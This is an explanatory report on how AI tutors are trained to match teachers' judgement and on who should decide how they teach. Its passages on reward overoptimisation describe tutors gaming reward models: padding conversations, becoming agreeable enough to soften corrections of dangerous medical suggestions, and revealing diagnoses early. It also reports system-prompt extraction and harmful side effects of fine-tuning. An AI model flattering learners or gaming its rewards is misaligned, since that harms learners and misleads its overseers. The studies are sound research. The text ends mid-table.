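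There is better evidence that models miss differences between countries. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, compared models' answers with those of 278,383 surveyed teachers. The models made countries look more alike than they are and overestimated both the benefits and the risks that teachers saw in AI. Telling a model to answer as a teacher from a particular country helped only a little. The survey covered opinions of AI, not teaching methods, but the results suggest that a developer can't adapt a tutor to Sweden or South Africa with one line in the system prompt.

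In *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 30 teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States described how they adapted chatbots' output. Letters to parents needed only small edits. Fixing test questions at the wrong level took repeated prompting, and teachers couldn't fix the output when the chatbot didn't support a local language or its filters blocked a topic. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), which tested models on Nepal's school curriculum, calls a similar problem a "Contextual Blindspot". For instance, a tutor that explains a universal idea through baseball may confuse a pupil in South Asia.

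The misfit in these studies appeared in general models, so a narrow panel of teachers didn't cause it. A panel from one country might correct it there but not elsewhere. There is less evidence about students' ages. Researchers don't seem to have aligned a tutor with secondary teachers' preferences and then tested it with six-year-olds, who may be unable to read a long guiding question.

### Training too hard on one score

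A reward model only approximates what its raters want, and training exploits its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in general chat. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters, and the researchers trained proxy reward models on its judgements. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

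The gold score roughly followed the formula

gold score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4 it is back to zero, and all the improvement has gone.

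*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't solve the problem. Developers can't use the 2022 study to work out how many comparisons from teachers would postpone the decline, because it found no clear rule for the size of the dataset, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

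Researchers have since seen similar effects in AI tutors. When Chang and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning to PEARL, its average teaching score rose from 81.5 to 88.6, while its conversations grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. Most of the extra rounds were probably unnecessary, because a later penalty for length removed them without lowering the average score.

The clearest case comes from medical education. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that rewarding friendliness in early experiments could make their tutor overly agreeable. It sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student suggested something dangerous. Rewarding the tutor when students reached the correct diagnosis taught it to reveal the diagnosis early. The team added a large penalty for unsafe replies and scored the teaching process separately. They don't say how often either problem occurred.

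Some rewards are designed around surface features. The engagement reward that Wang and colleagues used for their science tutor is based on features such as rhetorical questions, analogies and superlatives, because children in their logs tended to reply to messages that contained them. A tutor could earn this reward with a rhetorical question that no child could answer, although the researchers didn't test for that.

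The tutor gave away the key scientific term in 7 of 30 test conversations when it was trained with a penalty for naming the term, compared with 4 without the penalty. The researchers suspect that the penalty conflicted with the engagement reward, but a difference of three conversations could easily be chance.

Training on a score can also eliminate good teaching that the score doesn't measure. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a maths tutor called EDUARDO by rewarding a simulated pupil's success on a similar new problem. Requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% of the tutor's moves to 21.8%, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Requests to work independently fell to 0.0%. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for letting the pupil try the next one alone. Praise stayed rare, at about 2% of moves,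 because the reward didn't encourage it.

Models or simulated pupils supplied most of the scores in these studies. A small panel of teachers would have different blind spots, but the tutor could learn to exploit them in the same way. If the panel rarely saw a tutor step back and let the pupil work, its ratings would not train the tutor to do so.

Long strings of questions aren't always a sign of bad training. *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) gives the example of a pupil who correctly says that reading 128 pages in four days means 32 pages a day. DeepSeek-V3 replies, "Let's think about it again." This is poor tutoring, but the example doesn't show what caused it.

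Learners may also like being questioned. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, Socratic tutoring took 13.3 minutes and the other methods took about 7. The Socratic group still found the practice less burdensome than the group that got only explanations, especially among people who had started with low scores. Teachers in a busy classroom may have reasons to cut short a model's questioning that learners working alone don't share.

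### Tutoring habits in other uses

Training a model as a tutor might make it act like one outside lessons. For example, when an accountant asks for a formula, it might ask what she already knows about depreciation, which she doesn't want. This possibility matters most when a developer mixes tutoring data into a general model's training. Researchers have mainly measured a different side effect, the loss of ability.

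Macina and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fine-tuning a model to imitate tutoring conversations made it worse at solving maths problems itself. Reinforcement learning can limit this loss, and EDUARDO's largest version kept its accuracy. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (2025), imitation training made a programming tutor more Socratic but less accurate. Raters still preferred it, so asking them only which tutor they liked would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

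There is some evidence that the habits are hard to change with a prompt. When Macina and colleagues gave EDUARDO a prompt describing the teaching that a benchmark rewards, its behaviour barely changed, while the untrained model's changed a lot. But EDUARDO already taught in roughly that way, so little change was needed. A better test would be to tell it to stop teaching and give the answer.

Fine-tuning can have effects beyond its purpose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attempt to get models to describe such side effects themselves. Neither study involved tutors, so the accountant's problem remains an inference. A developer who uses the tutor only in a tutoring app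 can largely avoid it.

### A model without experts isn't neutral

A small group still shapes the model when teachers are left out. OpenAI's 40 contractors shaped InstructGPT, for example, and few pupils had any say in choosing them. General training also biases models towards giving the answer at once. Earlier research cited in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) typically found that models prompted in English default to a Western or even American culture unless told otherwise.

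Ordinary users may be worse raters than teachers. In an American survey published in 2017, Kelly Macdonald and colleagues found that 93% of the general public mistakenly believed in learning styles, compared with 76% of educators. Replacing the teachers on a panel with ordinary users would probably make that error more common.

EDUARDO offers some indirect support for experts' judgement. It trained a tutor by rewarding a simulated pupil's later success, without showing the tutor a rubric that experts had defined. Frontier models changed how they taught when they were given this rubric, and the tutor's mix of teaching moves was closer to theirs than that of any other model without the rubric. Rewarding later success therefore led to much the same teaching as the experts recommended. This is only modest evidence, because the pupil was simulated and separate rules already stopped the tutor from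 giving solutions away.

A few good teachers are probably a better guide to good teaching than many users who have never taught. That is a reason to ask teachers, but it doesn't justify assuming that 12 of them in one city represent the rest.

### Checks that could expose a narrow panel

The easiest check is to publish a description of the raters. It should include their number, countries, subjects and training, the ages they teach, how many judgements each person contributed, and whether they knew each other. Zhou and colleagues split themselves into two groups to write LIMA's training and test prompts, and disclosed that contact between the groups had given them some shared assumptions.

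A developer can also recruit a second panel separately, preferably in another country or type of school, and keep its judgements out of the training. Suppose the original panel prefers the new tutor to the old one in 70% of 300 comparisons, and the second panel does so in only 55% of another 300. The gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tutor has probably learned something that the first panel likes more than other teachers do.

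PEARL's developers did something similar with a second model as the judge. PEARL scored 13.3 points higher than the model it was built on when rated by their own reward model, and 15.1 points higher when rated by the outside judge, which gave lower scores overall. A second panel of teachers would still miss a mistaken belief that both panels share, such as the belief in learning styles, so the developer also needs someone to compare the rubric with research on learning.

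Scoring each group of pupils separately can reveal problems that an average hides. If teachers approve of 88% of a tutor's replies to 900 pupils without dyslexia and 58% of its replies to 100 pupils with dyslexia, the overall approval rate is 85%. The developer needs enough pupils in each group, since even with 100 the 58% could be off by about 10 points. Breaking the scores down by country, age and home language as well would show which other pupils the tutor's way of teaching doesn't suit.

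Finally, a developer can measure the model's habits before and after training, including how many questions it asks per message, how often it praises the user, how long conversations last and how often it invites the user to work alone. Repeating the measurements on requests from people who aren't pupils would show whether, for example, an accountant who asks for a formula still gets it.

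## Who gets to decide what good teaching is?

Whoever picks a tutor's raters, or writes the rubric they use, settles much of how the tutor will teach before anyone scores a reply. Five groups have some claim to make that choice, and they differ in what they know, whom they answer to and how they can change a model:

| Who | What they know | Whom they answer to | How their choice reaches the model |
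|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chosen experts | Research on learning, and their own teaching | The company | Instructions, demonstrations and ratings |
| A teacher or app builder | The class, or the product | The school and parents, or customers | The system instruction |
| A government | The curriculum and national results | Voters | Contracts, product standards and benchmarks |
| A teachers' union | What its members see at work | Its members | Agreements with companies, and pressure on governments |
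| Pupils and parents | What using the tutor is like, and what they want from school | Nobody, but they live with the result | Feedback, or refusing to use it |

### The experts behind study modes

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each gave their chatbots a mode for students that asks guiding questions before giving answers. All three companies say little about the educators who helped them.

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) credits "teachers, scientists, and pedagogy experts" with helping to write the system instructions for ChatGPT's study mode. They came from more than 40 institutions, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the experts or give the ages they taught. The student testers it quotes were at college, and one had used study mode to learn about sinusoidal positional encodings, a technical feature of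 language models. OpenAI designed the mode with college students in mind, but high-school students can use it too (Education Week, 2025).

The instructions are meant to promote active participation, a manageable cognitive load (how much the learner has to keep in mind at once), reflection on one's own thinking, curiosity, and useful feedback. The first four are also categories in the rubric Google published for LearnLM seven months earlier. Perhaps both companies' experts drew on the same research, which would be reassuring. Or OpenAI may have borrowed from Google, in which case two of the most widely used chatbots partly share one team's view of teaching.

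Google's version is called Guided Learning. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, says that Google set up a team of AI experts, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in 2022, and that the team worked with outside educators and students. Learners told the company that they wanted to get from quick answers to deeper understanding but didn't always know how. Heymans doesn't say how many learners said this or how old they were.

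Anthropic has disclosed less about its student mode than about a later product for American schoolteachers. *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives examples of the questions Claude will ask students, such as "How would you approach this problem?", and names three universities that adopted the product, but it credits no educators with designing the mode. *Claude for Teachers* describes sets of instructions for tasks such as lesson planning. Anthropic developed them with Learning Commons, which supplies school standards in a form that Claude can use, and revised them after feedback from classroom teachers, some of them at Prospect Schools in Brooklyn. It then published the instructions and an account of how it evaluated them, so outsiders can criticise its choices. However, these instructions are for helping adults prepare lessons, not for tutoring pupils.

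OpenAI used instructions instead of training because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. Using instructions also made it possible for outsiders to read and dispute them. In the blog post *OpenAI* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes getting ChatGPT to reveal the instructions. Several approaches produced the same text, so he thinks it is genuine. OpenAI plans to train the behaviour into its main models eventually, and then there will be no such text to read. Google has already taken this step, according to its *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*, which describes adding LearnLM directly to Gemini 2.5.

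Learners can still ignore the experts. ChatGPT's users can turn study mode off mid-conversation, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* describes Claude's version as one option in a menu of styles. As with EduChat, the pupil chooses how the chatbot teaches her. An OpenAI employee told Education Week that the company wanted study mode to be "learner-led", which suits motivated undergraduates better than tired twelve-year-olds.

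### Pedagogical instruction following

Google's LearnLM team tried to avoid choosing a single definition of good teaching. After it published its first report, schools, education companies, non-profits and government agencies contacted the team, which held more than 20 follow-up interviews. It concluded that the ideal behaviour of a tutor is "prohibitively difficult to define" across so many ages, subjects, languages, cultures, products and philosophies. What works in one setting may even contradict what works in another, so the team left the choice to the teacher or developer.

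The most common request was for a model that follows such a person's instructions reliably, even when a student tries to get around them. Fine-tuning a separate model for every app would work for a while, but it is expensive, and better general models soon outperform the fine-tuned ones. The team therefore trained one model to teach in whatever way the system instruction describes, which *LearnLM* calls pedagogical instruction following.

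Each demonstration in the training data is a conversation that opens with a system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Some instructions, such as "do not reveal the answer", are easy to check, while others, such as "use a motivating tone", take judgement.

The instructions have to be specific because the model learns to ignore any text that doesn't help it predict the tutor's next words. Suppose the tutor responds to a mistake with a question in half of the conversations and with a worked example in the other half. If they all open with "You are a good maths tutor", the model can do no better than give each response a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, whether or not it uses the instruction. If instead the first half open with "Ask a question before you explain anything" and the second half with "Show a worked example first", a model that uses the instruction can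 predict the response almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. Training then strengthens the connection between the instruction and the reply. A developer who trains on vague instructions risks teaching the model to ignore a teacher's precise ones later.

Each conversation again began with a different instruction, and raters now labelled how closely sample replies followed it. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it for RLHF. Demonstrations alone had helped somewhat, but RLHF helped much more. The team attributes this to the labels capturing fine distinctions in how to interpret an instruction over a long conversation.

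Finally, the team mixed all this data into Gemini's fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It had trained the first LearnLM separately, after Google finished training Gemini. Mixing the data keeps the model from losing its ability to reason and stay factual while it learns to teach. Tutoring usually conflicts with a chatbot's ordinary habits, but the conflict is smaller here because the tutoring examples include instructions to tutor. In principle, the accountant who wants a formula should get one, since nothing in her conversation tells the model to act as a tutor.

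The method also lets teachers with opposite views of teaching agree on how to label replies. They can agree that the guiding question is the better reply to the bracket mistake when the instruction is "guide with questions and don't reveal the answer", and that the worked solution is better when it is "show one full solution, then set a similar problem". In Siththaranjan and colleagues' terms, the instruction moves some of the hidden context into the prompt, where the reward model can use it. The 60 teachers who prefer a hint and the 40 who prefer an explanation can each have the tutor they want.

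### What the instructions leave undecided

Leaving pedagogy to the teacher does nothing for pupils whose teachers aren't involved. The model still has to respond without a teacher's instructions. A pupil who pastes her equation into an ordinary chatbot at home will probably get the solution. If she finds Guided Learning, she gets Google's choice of teaching.

Google's own view of teaching also shaped how the team tested the model. Every tutor in the 2024 evaluation was scored on the same 29 questions, whatever its instructions, many of them about active learning, reflection and curiosity. A tutor that perfectly obeyed an instruction to lecture would therefore have lost marks. The team acknowledges that it needs to work with a wider range of people to make sure the rubric suits all learners.

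Raters, too, have to interpret the instructions. Suppose the instruction is "do not reveal the answer" and the pupil asks, "Is it 4?" Some raters would accept "Yes, well done." Others would count it as revealing the answer, as one of Google's earlier automatic checks did. The reward model learns whichever interpretation is more common among the raters, and a teacher who meant the other one may never find out why the tutor behaves that way. Google describes the raters' task but doesn't report how many there were, their professions or countries, or how often they agreed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether teachers decided what counts as revealing the answer when Gemini is trained.

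Most classroom teachers probably won't write these instructions. Many teachers on Tutoria never edited a draft, and writing a page of instructions is more work than editing a sentence. Google modelled its training instructions on those it had seen developers use. "The teacher or developer" will often be the developer of an app that a school has bought, who knows the product well but has never met the class. The teacher may not be able to read the instructions.

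A teacher who does write a system instruction can get it wrong. "Match each explanation to the pupil's learning style" is clear and specific, and going by the surveys of teachers, many would approve of it. A model trained to follow instructions should follow this one. Google could train the model to refuse or object, but then Google would again be deciding what good teaching is. The pupil can't overrule the instruction, because Gemini gives system instructions priority over anything the user types. Teachers asked for this, and most classrooms work the same way, though a pupil in a classroom can at least complain to someone.

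Even with these gaps, instruction following seems better than training one style into every conversation. A teacher knows which pupils the model will be teaching, and one who dislikes the result can change a sentence of the instructions and try again the same afternoon.

### England's plan

Governments have so far mostly regulated AI tutors, as China has with its rules on emotional support. In England, the UK government also wants to help build them. Its January 2026 announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, said teachers and companies would create the tools together and schools would have them by the end of 2027. The tools are meant to give poorer pupils some of the one-to-one help that richer families buy.

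In April, the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* invited bids to develop tools for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) in English, maths, science and languages. Up to eight companies would receive £300,000 each. The tools must follow the national curriculum and meet the Department for Education's product safety standards, and nobody may train AI on pupils' work without their parents' permission.

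The standards already contain a view of teaching, since products that follow them should avoid giving full solutions by default. New national benchmarks will go further. A government AI team is writing them with "hundreds of teachers", who supply example classroom conversations and criteria for scoring a model's replies. That is a much larger group than any company has described for its study mode. But the government didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the teachers, which matters more than how many there are. A random sample of 400 teachers would be enough to estimate, within about five percentage points, the share of the profession that prefers a hint to a full solution, but an estimate based on 400 volunteers who are keen on AI could be much further off.

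The purpose of the benchmarks has also narrowed. In January the government promised benchmarks so that parents and teachers could be confident in the tools pupils use. Its later page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, describes them as a minimum standard for the underlying models before trials begin, and says they are not meant for now to show schools which tools are suitable. The page lists both the tutoring trials and the benchmarks as being in the "discovery" phase. It mentions a taskforce of leading experts on pedagogy, safety and AI but doesn't name them.

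Kenney (2026), in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*, reports that Google was one of eight suppliers the government selected in June, but that the consultancy PA Consulting replaced it within weeks. The government said it would not offer one supplier better terms than the others, and Google didn't comment. The other seven, including the publisher Pearson and the maths company Eedi, remained. Then the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the technology department that was running the programme with the Department for Education. It was unclear which department would take over its share of the programme, whether the tools would be chatbots, or how closely teachers would supervise them.

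Each supplier develops its tool with its own partner schools, so companies still influence which teachers they hear from. Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), the official procurement record, assigns the intellectual property in any prototype to the supplier and states that it won't be widely shared. The government plans to publish the programme's main insights in an online "reading room", but these may or may not include the prompts and rubrics that teachers helped to write.

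Some professional tutors have asked the government to talk to them before introducing AI tools, and they worry about safeguarding and a lack of human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). Cat Scutt of the Chartered College of Teaching, the membership body for teachers, was more positive and said that working with teachers would make success much more likely (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*).

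The education researcher Ben Williamson makes a more basic objection, that a national standard for AI tutoring treats the technology as settled when it should be "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*). Ministers could fairly reply that they are the democratic part of the process because, unlike companies, they can be voted out. But voters choose a government for many reasons at once, and hardly anyone will vote on the basis of a scoring rubric for algebra hints. The political disruption to the programme in 2026 came from a reorganisation of Whitehall, not a disagreement about teaching.

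### Teachers' unions

A union can speak for far more teachers than any panel. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has 1.8 million members, including school staff, health workers and government employees. In July 2025 it set up the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. The academy has a budget of $23 million over five years, and its partners include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, welcomed the academy in *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025) as a way to put teachers "in the driver's seat".

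The union's main achievement so far concerns data and safety. On 9 September 2026 the AFT, its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a standard that American school districts can add to their contracts with the company and legally enforce. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* lists ten protections, including human review of high-risk decisions, plain-language guides for families, and a duty to report data breaches within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed at the time. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped they would sign soon, and Anthropic said it was working with the union on the standard.

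None of the ten protections in Microsoft's agreement defines good teaching. The closest is a ban on AI companions, which *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes as chatbots that simulate human relationships and give pupils continuous emotional support. An AI tutor could explain too soon or ask pointless questions without breaking the agreement.

Protecting data from pupils and teachers may reduce teachers' influence over how models teach. Apart from a narrow exception for safety, Microsoft can't use this data to train or improve an AI model. If a teacher in Ohio deletes a worked solution and types a better question, Microsoft can't use her correction as a training demonstration. Anthropic makes a similar promise in Claude for Teachers. Pupils' privacy is a good reason for the rule, but the rule means that models will keep learning about teaching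 from people whom companies recruit and pay. A separate scheme in which teachers chose to donate corrections, with everything about pupils removed, could restore some of teachers' influence.

The union has taken a clearer position on when pupils should use AI. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on AI for pupils in elementary schools. New York City has since paused pupils' use of AI tools for a year in its elementary and middle schools and most of its high schools. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, supports the pause and wants trained teachers to examine the tools before the city considers lifting it.

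Some critics think the union has compromised itself by accepting the companies' money. firstfish argues in *An Uncomfortable Union* that the companies ultimately want to replace teachers. Weingarten says the companies have kept their promise to stay out of the academy's curriculum, although they were slower to accept the privacy standard because it would mean changing their products (Education Week, 2026). She isn't neutral, but the union has since obtained a binding agreement from one funder and campaigned to keep all three funders' products away from young children, so the money hasn't silenced it. It is harder to know whether the money affects what the union doesn't ask for.

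Other objections from the profession concern the whole idea of an AI tutor. In Education International's *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), the education professor Punya Mishra argues that enthusiasm for AI tutors depends on seeing teaching as the delivery of information. He recalls a science teacher in New Delhi who noticed his interest in the subject and told his mother, which changed how he saw himself. Mishra's claim about enthusiasm is a little unfair to the people who build study modes, since Google's team also describes learning as more than the transfer of information. His story about the teacher is harder to answer, because raters who score transcripts can't give marks for a conversation with a child's mother, so training won't teach a model anything about it.

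A union also takes a single position on behalf of members who disagree. If 60% of them preferred hints, an official policy in favour of hints would override the other 40%, just as a majority vote in a dataset would. Unions may be wise to negotiate over privacy but not over how to respond to the bracket mistake.

### Pupils and parents

Pupils and parents have gained some control over data but hardly any over teaching. In England, parents can refuse to let companies train AI on their children's work. Under the AFT's agreement with Microsoft, families get a guide that explains how the products work. Neither arrangement gives them a say in how a tutor should respond to a mistake.

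When companies consult learners, they mostly choose adults, such as OpenAI's college testers and the university students in Google's early workshops. The British government held long discussions with parents and pupils for research on public attitudes to AI in education, published in 2024. Participants felt strongly that pupils' work belonged to the pupils, and the later rule on parental permission fits that view. This shows that families can influence policy when consulted. But the discussions weren't designed to produce instructions or ratings for a tutor.

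In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into written principles and trained a model to follow them. A school district could do something similar with parents and older pupils, using questions such as "Should the tutor tell my child the answer after three failed attempts?" It would need to recruit carefully, because the parents with time to take part are unlikely to be typical.

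Children also have a claim to be heard. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives a child who can form views the right to express them on matters that affect the child, and requires adults to give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. A twelve-year-old can't judge which reply will teach her more algebra, but she knows whether a hint confused her or whether she has stopped reading the tutor's messages. A developer can use that information even if it thinks children should have no vote.

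### Expertise and democratic say

One argument for letting experts decide is that some common beliefs about teaching are false. Americans overall are even more likely than educators to believe in learning styles, for example. Learners can also misjudge their own progress. In a 2019 experiment with physics students at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more from active classes but felt that they had learned more from polished lectures. A tutor designed by popular vote might therefore explain everything smoothly but teach little, and public approval would not do much to help the pupils it taught badly. It would be odd to call it undemocratic to leave the design to experts, since passengers don't vote on the design of aircraft either.

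However, people agree less about what school is for than aircraft passengers do about wanting to land safely. As the dispute over aims showed, knowing how children learn doesn't settle how much speed in algebra to give up for independence. The philosopher David Estlund has a good reply to those who think knowledge alone confers authority: you may be right, but what makes you boss? School is also compulsory. A family can refuse a tutoring app at home but often can't refuse one that the school uses, and people who must live under a decision have a stronger claim to a say in it. Experts are also a small group with its own blind spots, which outsiders can correct only if they can see and challenge the experts' decisions.

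Democratic control also has dangers, such as a majority excluding a minority's language or history from what the tutor teaches. Amy Gutmann argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over schooling, and that even a majority may not use that authority to suppress discussion of different ways of life or to exclude any child from a good education. Her argument about schools also applies to a tutor that schools provide.

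Sharing authority works better if different people decide different questions. Researchers can test whether a pupil is more likely to solve the next equation alone after a hint or after a worked example. The public and its representatives should decide how much extra time a school spends on making pupils independent, and the pupil's teacher should decide what the pupil needs that day. At the moment, a company's product team often settles all three questions with a single system instruction.

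England's rule against giving full solutions by default shows why the separation matters. If officials wrote it because they think full solutions make pupils learn less, evidence could overturn it. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes trials of guided AI modes planned for English schools in 2027. But if officials wrote the rule because they think children ought to struggle a little before getting help, no trial can refute them, and parents and teachers should be able to argue with them about it. The department could make that possible by publishing its reason next to the rule.

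## Does expert approval predict learning?

Training an AI tutor on experts' approval makes it better at winning that approval, but pupils benefit only to the extent that they learn more from teaching experts approve of. Researchers have tested this link much more often with human teachers than with AI tutors, and have usually found that experts' approval predicts learning only weakly.

### The same conversations, judged twice

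In May 2025 Google's LearnLM team compared five models as tutors (*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, 2025). It recruited 189 educators to play learners and collected 1,333 pairs of conversations. For each pair, an educator talked to two unlabelled models in turn about the same scenario. About three people from a pool of 206 educators and teaching specialists then judged each pair from the transcripts.

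Educators who had played the learners and educators who had only read the conversations both judged which tutor helped more with the learner's goal. The first group ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o equal first, while the second clearly preferred Gemini. Excluding ties, the second group also judged Gemini the better tutor in 61.0% of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o and in 71% to 82% of its match-ups with the other three models. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but called it "not good at all" as a tutor.

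Google's team says the gap exists because what students find helpful at the time is often not good teaching. That may be right, but the readers had just scored both tutors on a 25-item rubric about things like active learning and curiosity, which could have influenced their answer about the goal.

The test can't show which group was right. The developer of the winning model ran it, adults played the pupils, and nobody measured learning. Google's team acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the model improves learning outcomes, and calls for randomised trials.

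The team also explains why experts might misjudge an AI tutor in particular. Socratic questioning works partly because pupils trust and respect their teacher, but they tend to treat a chatbot as a service. An educator playing a pupil will usually answer the guiding question about the bracket, while a real twelve-year-old might close the window and ask another chatbot for the solution. An expert who reads only the educator's transcript would not see this behaviour.

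### Can experts recognise an effective teacher?

*Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?* (Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu, 2011) reports three experiments using videos of teachers whose effectiveness was already known from their pupils' test results. In one, which Wiliam describes in *Teacher quality*, 165 American school leaders watched eight teachers giving a lesson on fractions. For three years running, the pupils of four of these teachers had made two to three months more progress a year than the local average, and the pupils of the other four had fallen short of it by a similar amount. The leaders had to say which group each teacher belonged to. On average they classified 3.85 of the eight teachers correctly, slightly fewer than the four expected from guessing.

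The leaders nevertheless agreed with each other almost 75% of the time. A shared impression of each teacher could explain this. If each leader agrees with the shared impression 85% of the time, two leaders agree with each other 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of the time. If that impression is right about four teachers and wrong about the other four, leaders judge four of the eight correctly on average.

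In another experiment, even trained observers who scored longer videos with an established rubric called CLASS were right no more than 50% of the time, according to a teacher educator's notes on *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?* In the first experiment, primary-school children did slightly better than any group of adults. The adults seem to have relied heavily on whether the pupils looked engaged.

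The experiments by Strong and colleagues included too few teachers to support their conclusion that judges can't identify successful teachers, however experienced the judges are. Having 165 leaders didn't make up for having only eight videos, because the leaders formed similar impressions. One charming but ineffective teacher could fool most of them at once, and a different eight teachers might have produced a noticeably better or worse score.

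Larger studies have found a weak link between observers' scores and pupils' progress. According to J-PAL, a research centre on poverty policy, the Measures of Effective Teaching project found that observations helped identify teachers whose pupils got higher test scores. In a later analysis of the project's data, reproduced by Inglis (2019) in *Evidence in Education*, observers' scores on seven aspects of teaching had correlations of 0.13 to 0.28 with pupils' progress, after correction for measurement error. Classroom management had the strongest link and understanding of the content the weakest. For comparison, Inglis puts the correlation between height and intelligence at about 0.20.

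These correlations can be turned into the kind of choice a rater makes in a preference comparison. If both measures follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen teachers is also the more effective one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This gives 54% for a correlation of 0.13 and 59% for 0.28. Such ratings are still useful when there are many candidates. With a correlation of 0.2, the highest-rated of ten tutors would on average be about 0.3 standard deviations more effective than a typical one, compared with about 1.5 for the most effective of the ten.

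In *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction* (Hill, Blazar and colleagues, 2013), observers watched at least five lessons by each of 27 teachers, then predicted which fifth of the district each teacher fell into, judged by pupils' progress. They were wrong about half the time, and in one district about three-quarters of the time. The teachers all came from the bottom, middle or top fifth. Someone who knew this and guessed would have been wrong two-thirds of the time, so the observers had learned something from the lessons.

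Observers' judgements predict pupils' progress poorly partly because progress is itself a noisy measure of a teacher. Hill and colleagues cite studies in which teachers' scores in consecutive years correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. Wiliam describes a study in New York City that applied the same kind of analysis to pupils' height. Teachers' apparent effects on height varied only 20% less than their effects on achievement, even though teachers do not affect how tall pupils grow. An observer with perfect judgement would therefore still seem to make many mistakes when checked against pupils' progress.

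Observers also give teachers credit for their pupils' ability. In another study that Wiliam cites, maths teachers with classes in the top fifth for achievement were over six times as likely to get the highest rating as those with classes in the bottom fifth. Someone reading an AI tutor's transcripts could likewise overrate the tutor if it happened to get quicker pupils.

A more basic difficulty is that an observer sees how pupils perform during a lesson, not what they remember later. Wiliam quotes a review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, which found that the conditions that cause the most errors during practice often produce the most learning. If the pupil with the bracket mistake gets three more equations wrong before she works out why, the session may look like a failure, but she may remember the rule longer than a classmate who copied a correct solution.

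### Approval and outcomes in 310 classroom cases

Experts may find it easier to judge a single decision than a whole teacher. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,492 accounts by trainee teachers in Czech schools. Each describes a pupil's difficult behaviour, what the trainee did about it and what happened next. Education specialists sorted the outcomes into failure, partial or short-term success, and long-term success. *Edustories* also compared five education experts with six language models on 310 of these cases.

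The models predicted the outcome of each intervention directly, while the experts rated how appropriate it was on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers counted a rating of −2 as a prediction of failure, −1 or 0 as short-term success, and +1 or +2 as long-term success. This is a little unfair to the experts as forecasters, but it is a nearly exact test of whether their approval predicts results.

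The experts' ratings matched the reported outcome in 57.3% to 64.2% of cases. The experts gave the same label 82.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74, so they again agreed with one another more often than with the reported outcome. The best of the six models, Qwen3-30B, was right in 58.0% of cases, and the worst in 45.7%. All six were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest current models could do.

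The best expert's 64.2% accuracy may be less than three points better than always predicting long-term success. Qwen3-30B's published error rates match its 58.0% accuracy if about 185 of the 300 cases were long-term successes. The paper elsewhere gives their share as 44.6%, but that doesn't fit the accuracy figures. If 185 is right, always predicting long-term success would have been correct about 62% of the time, more often than any of the models.

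| Reported outcome | Best expert correct | Best model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0% | 41.7% |
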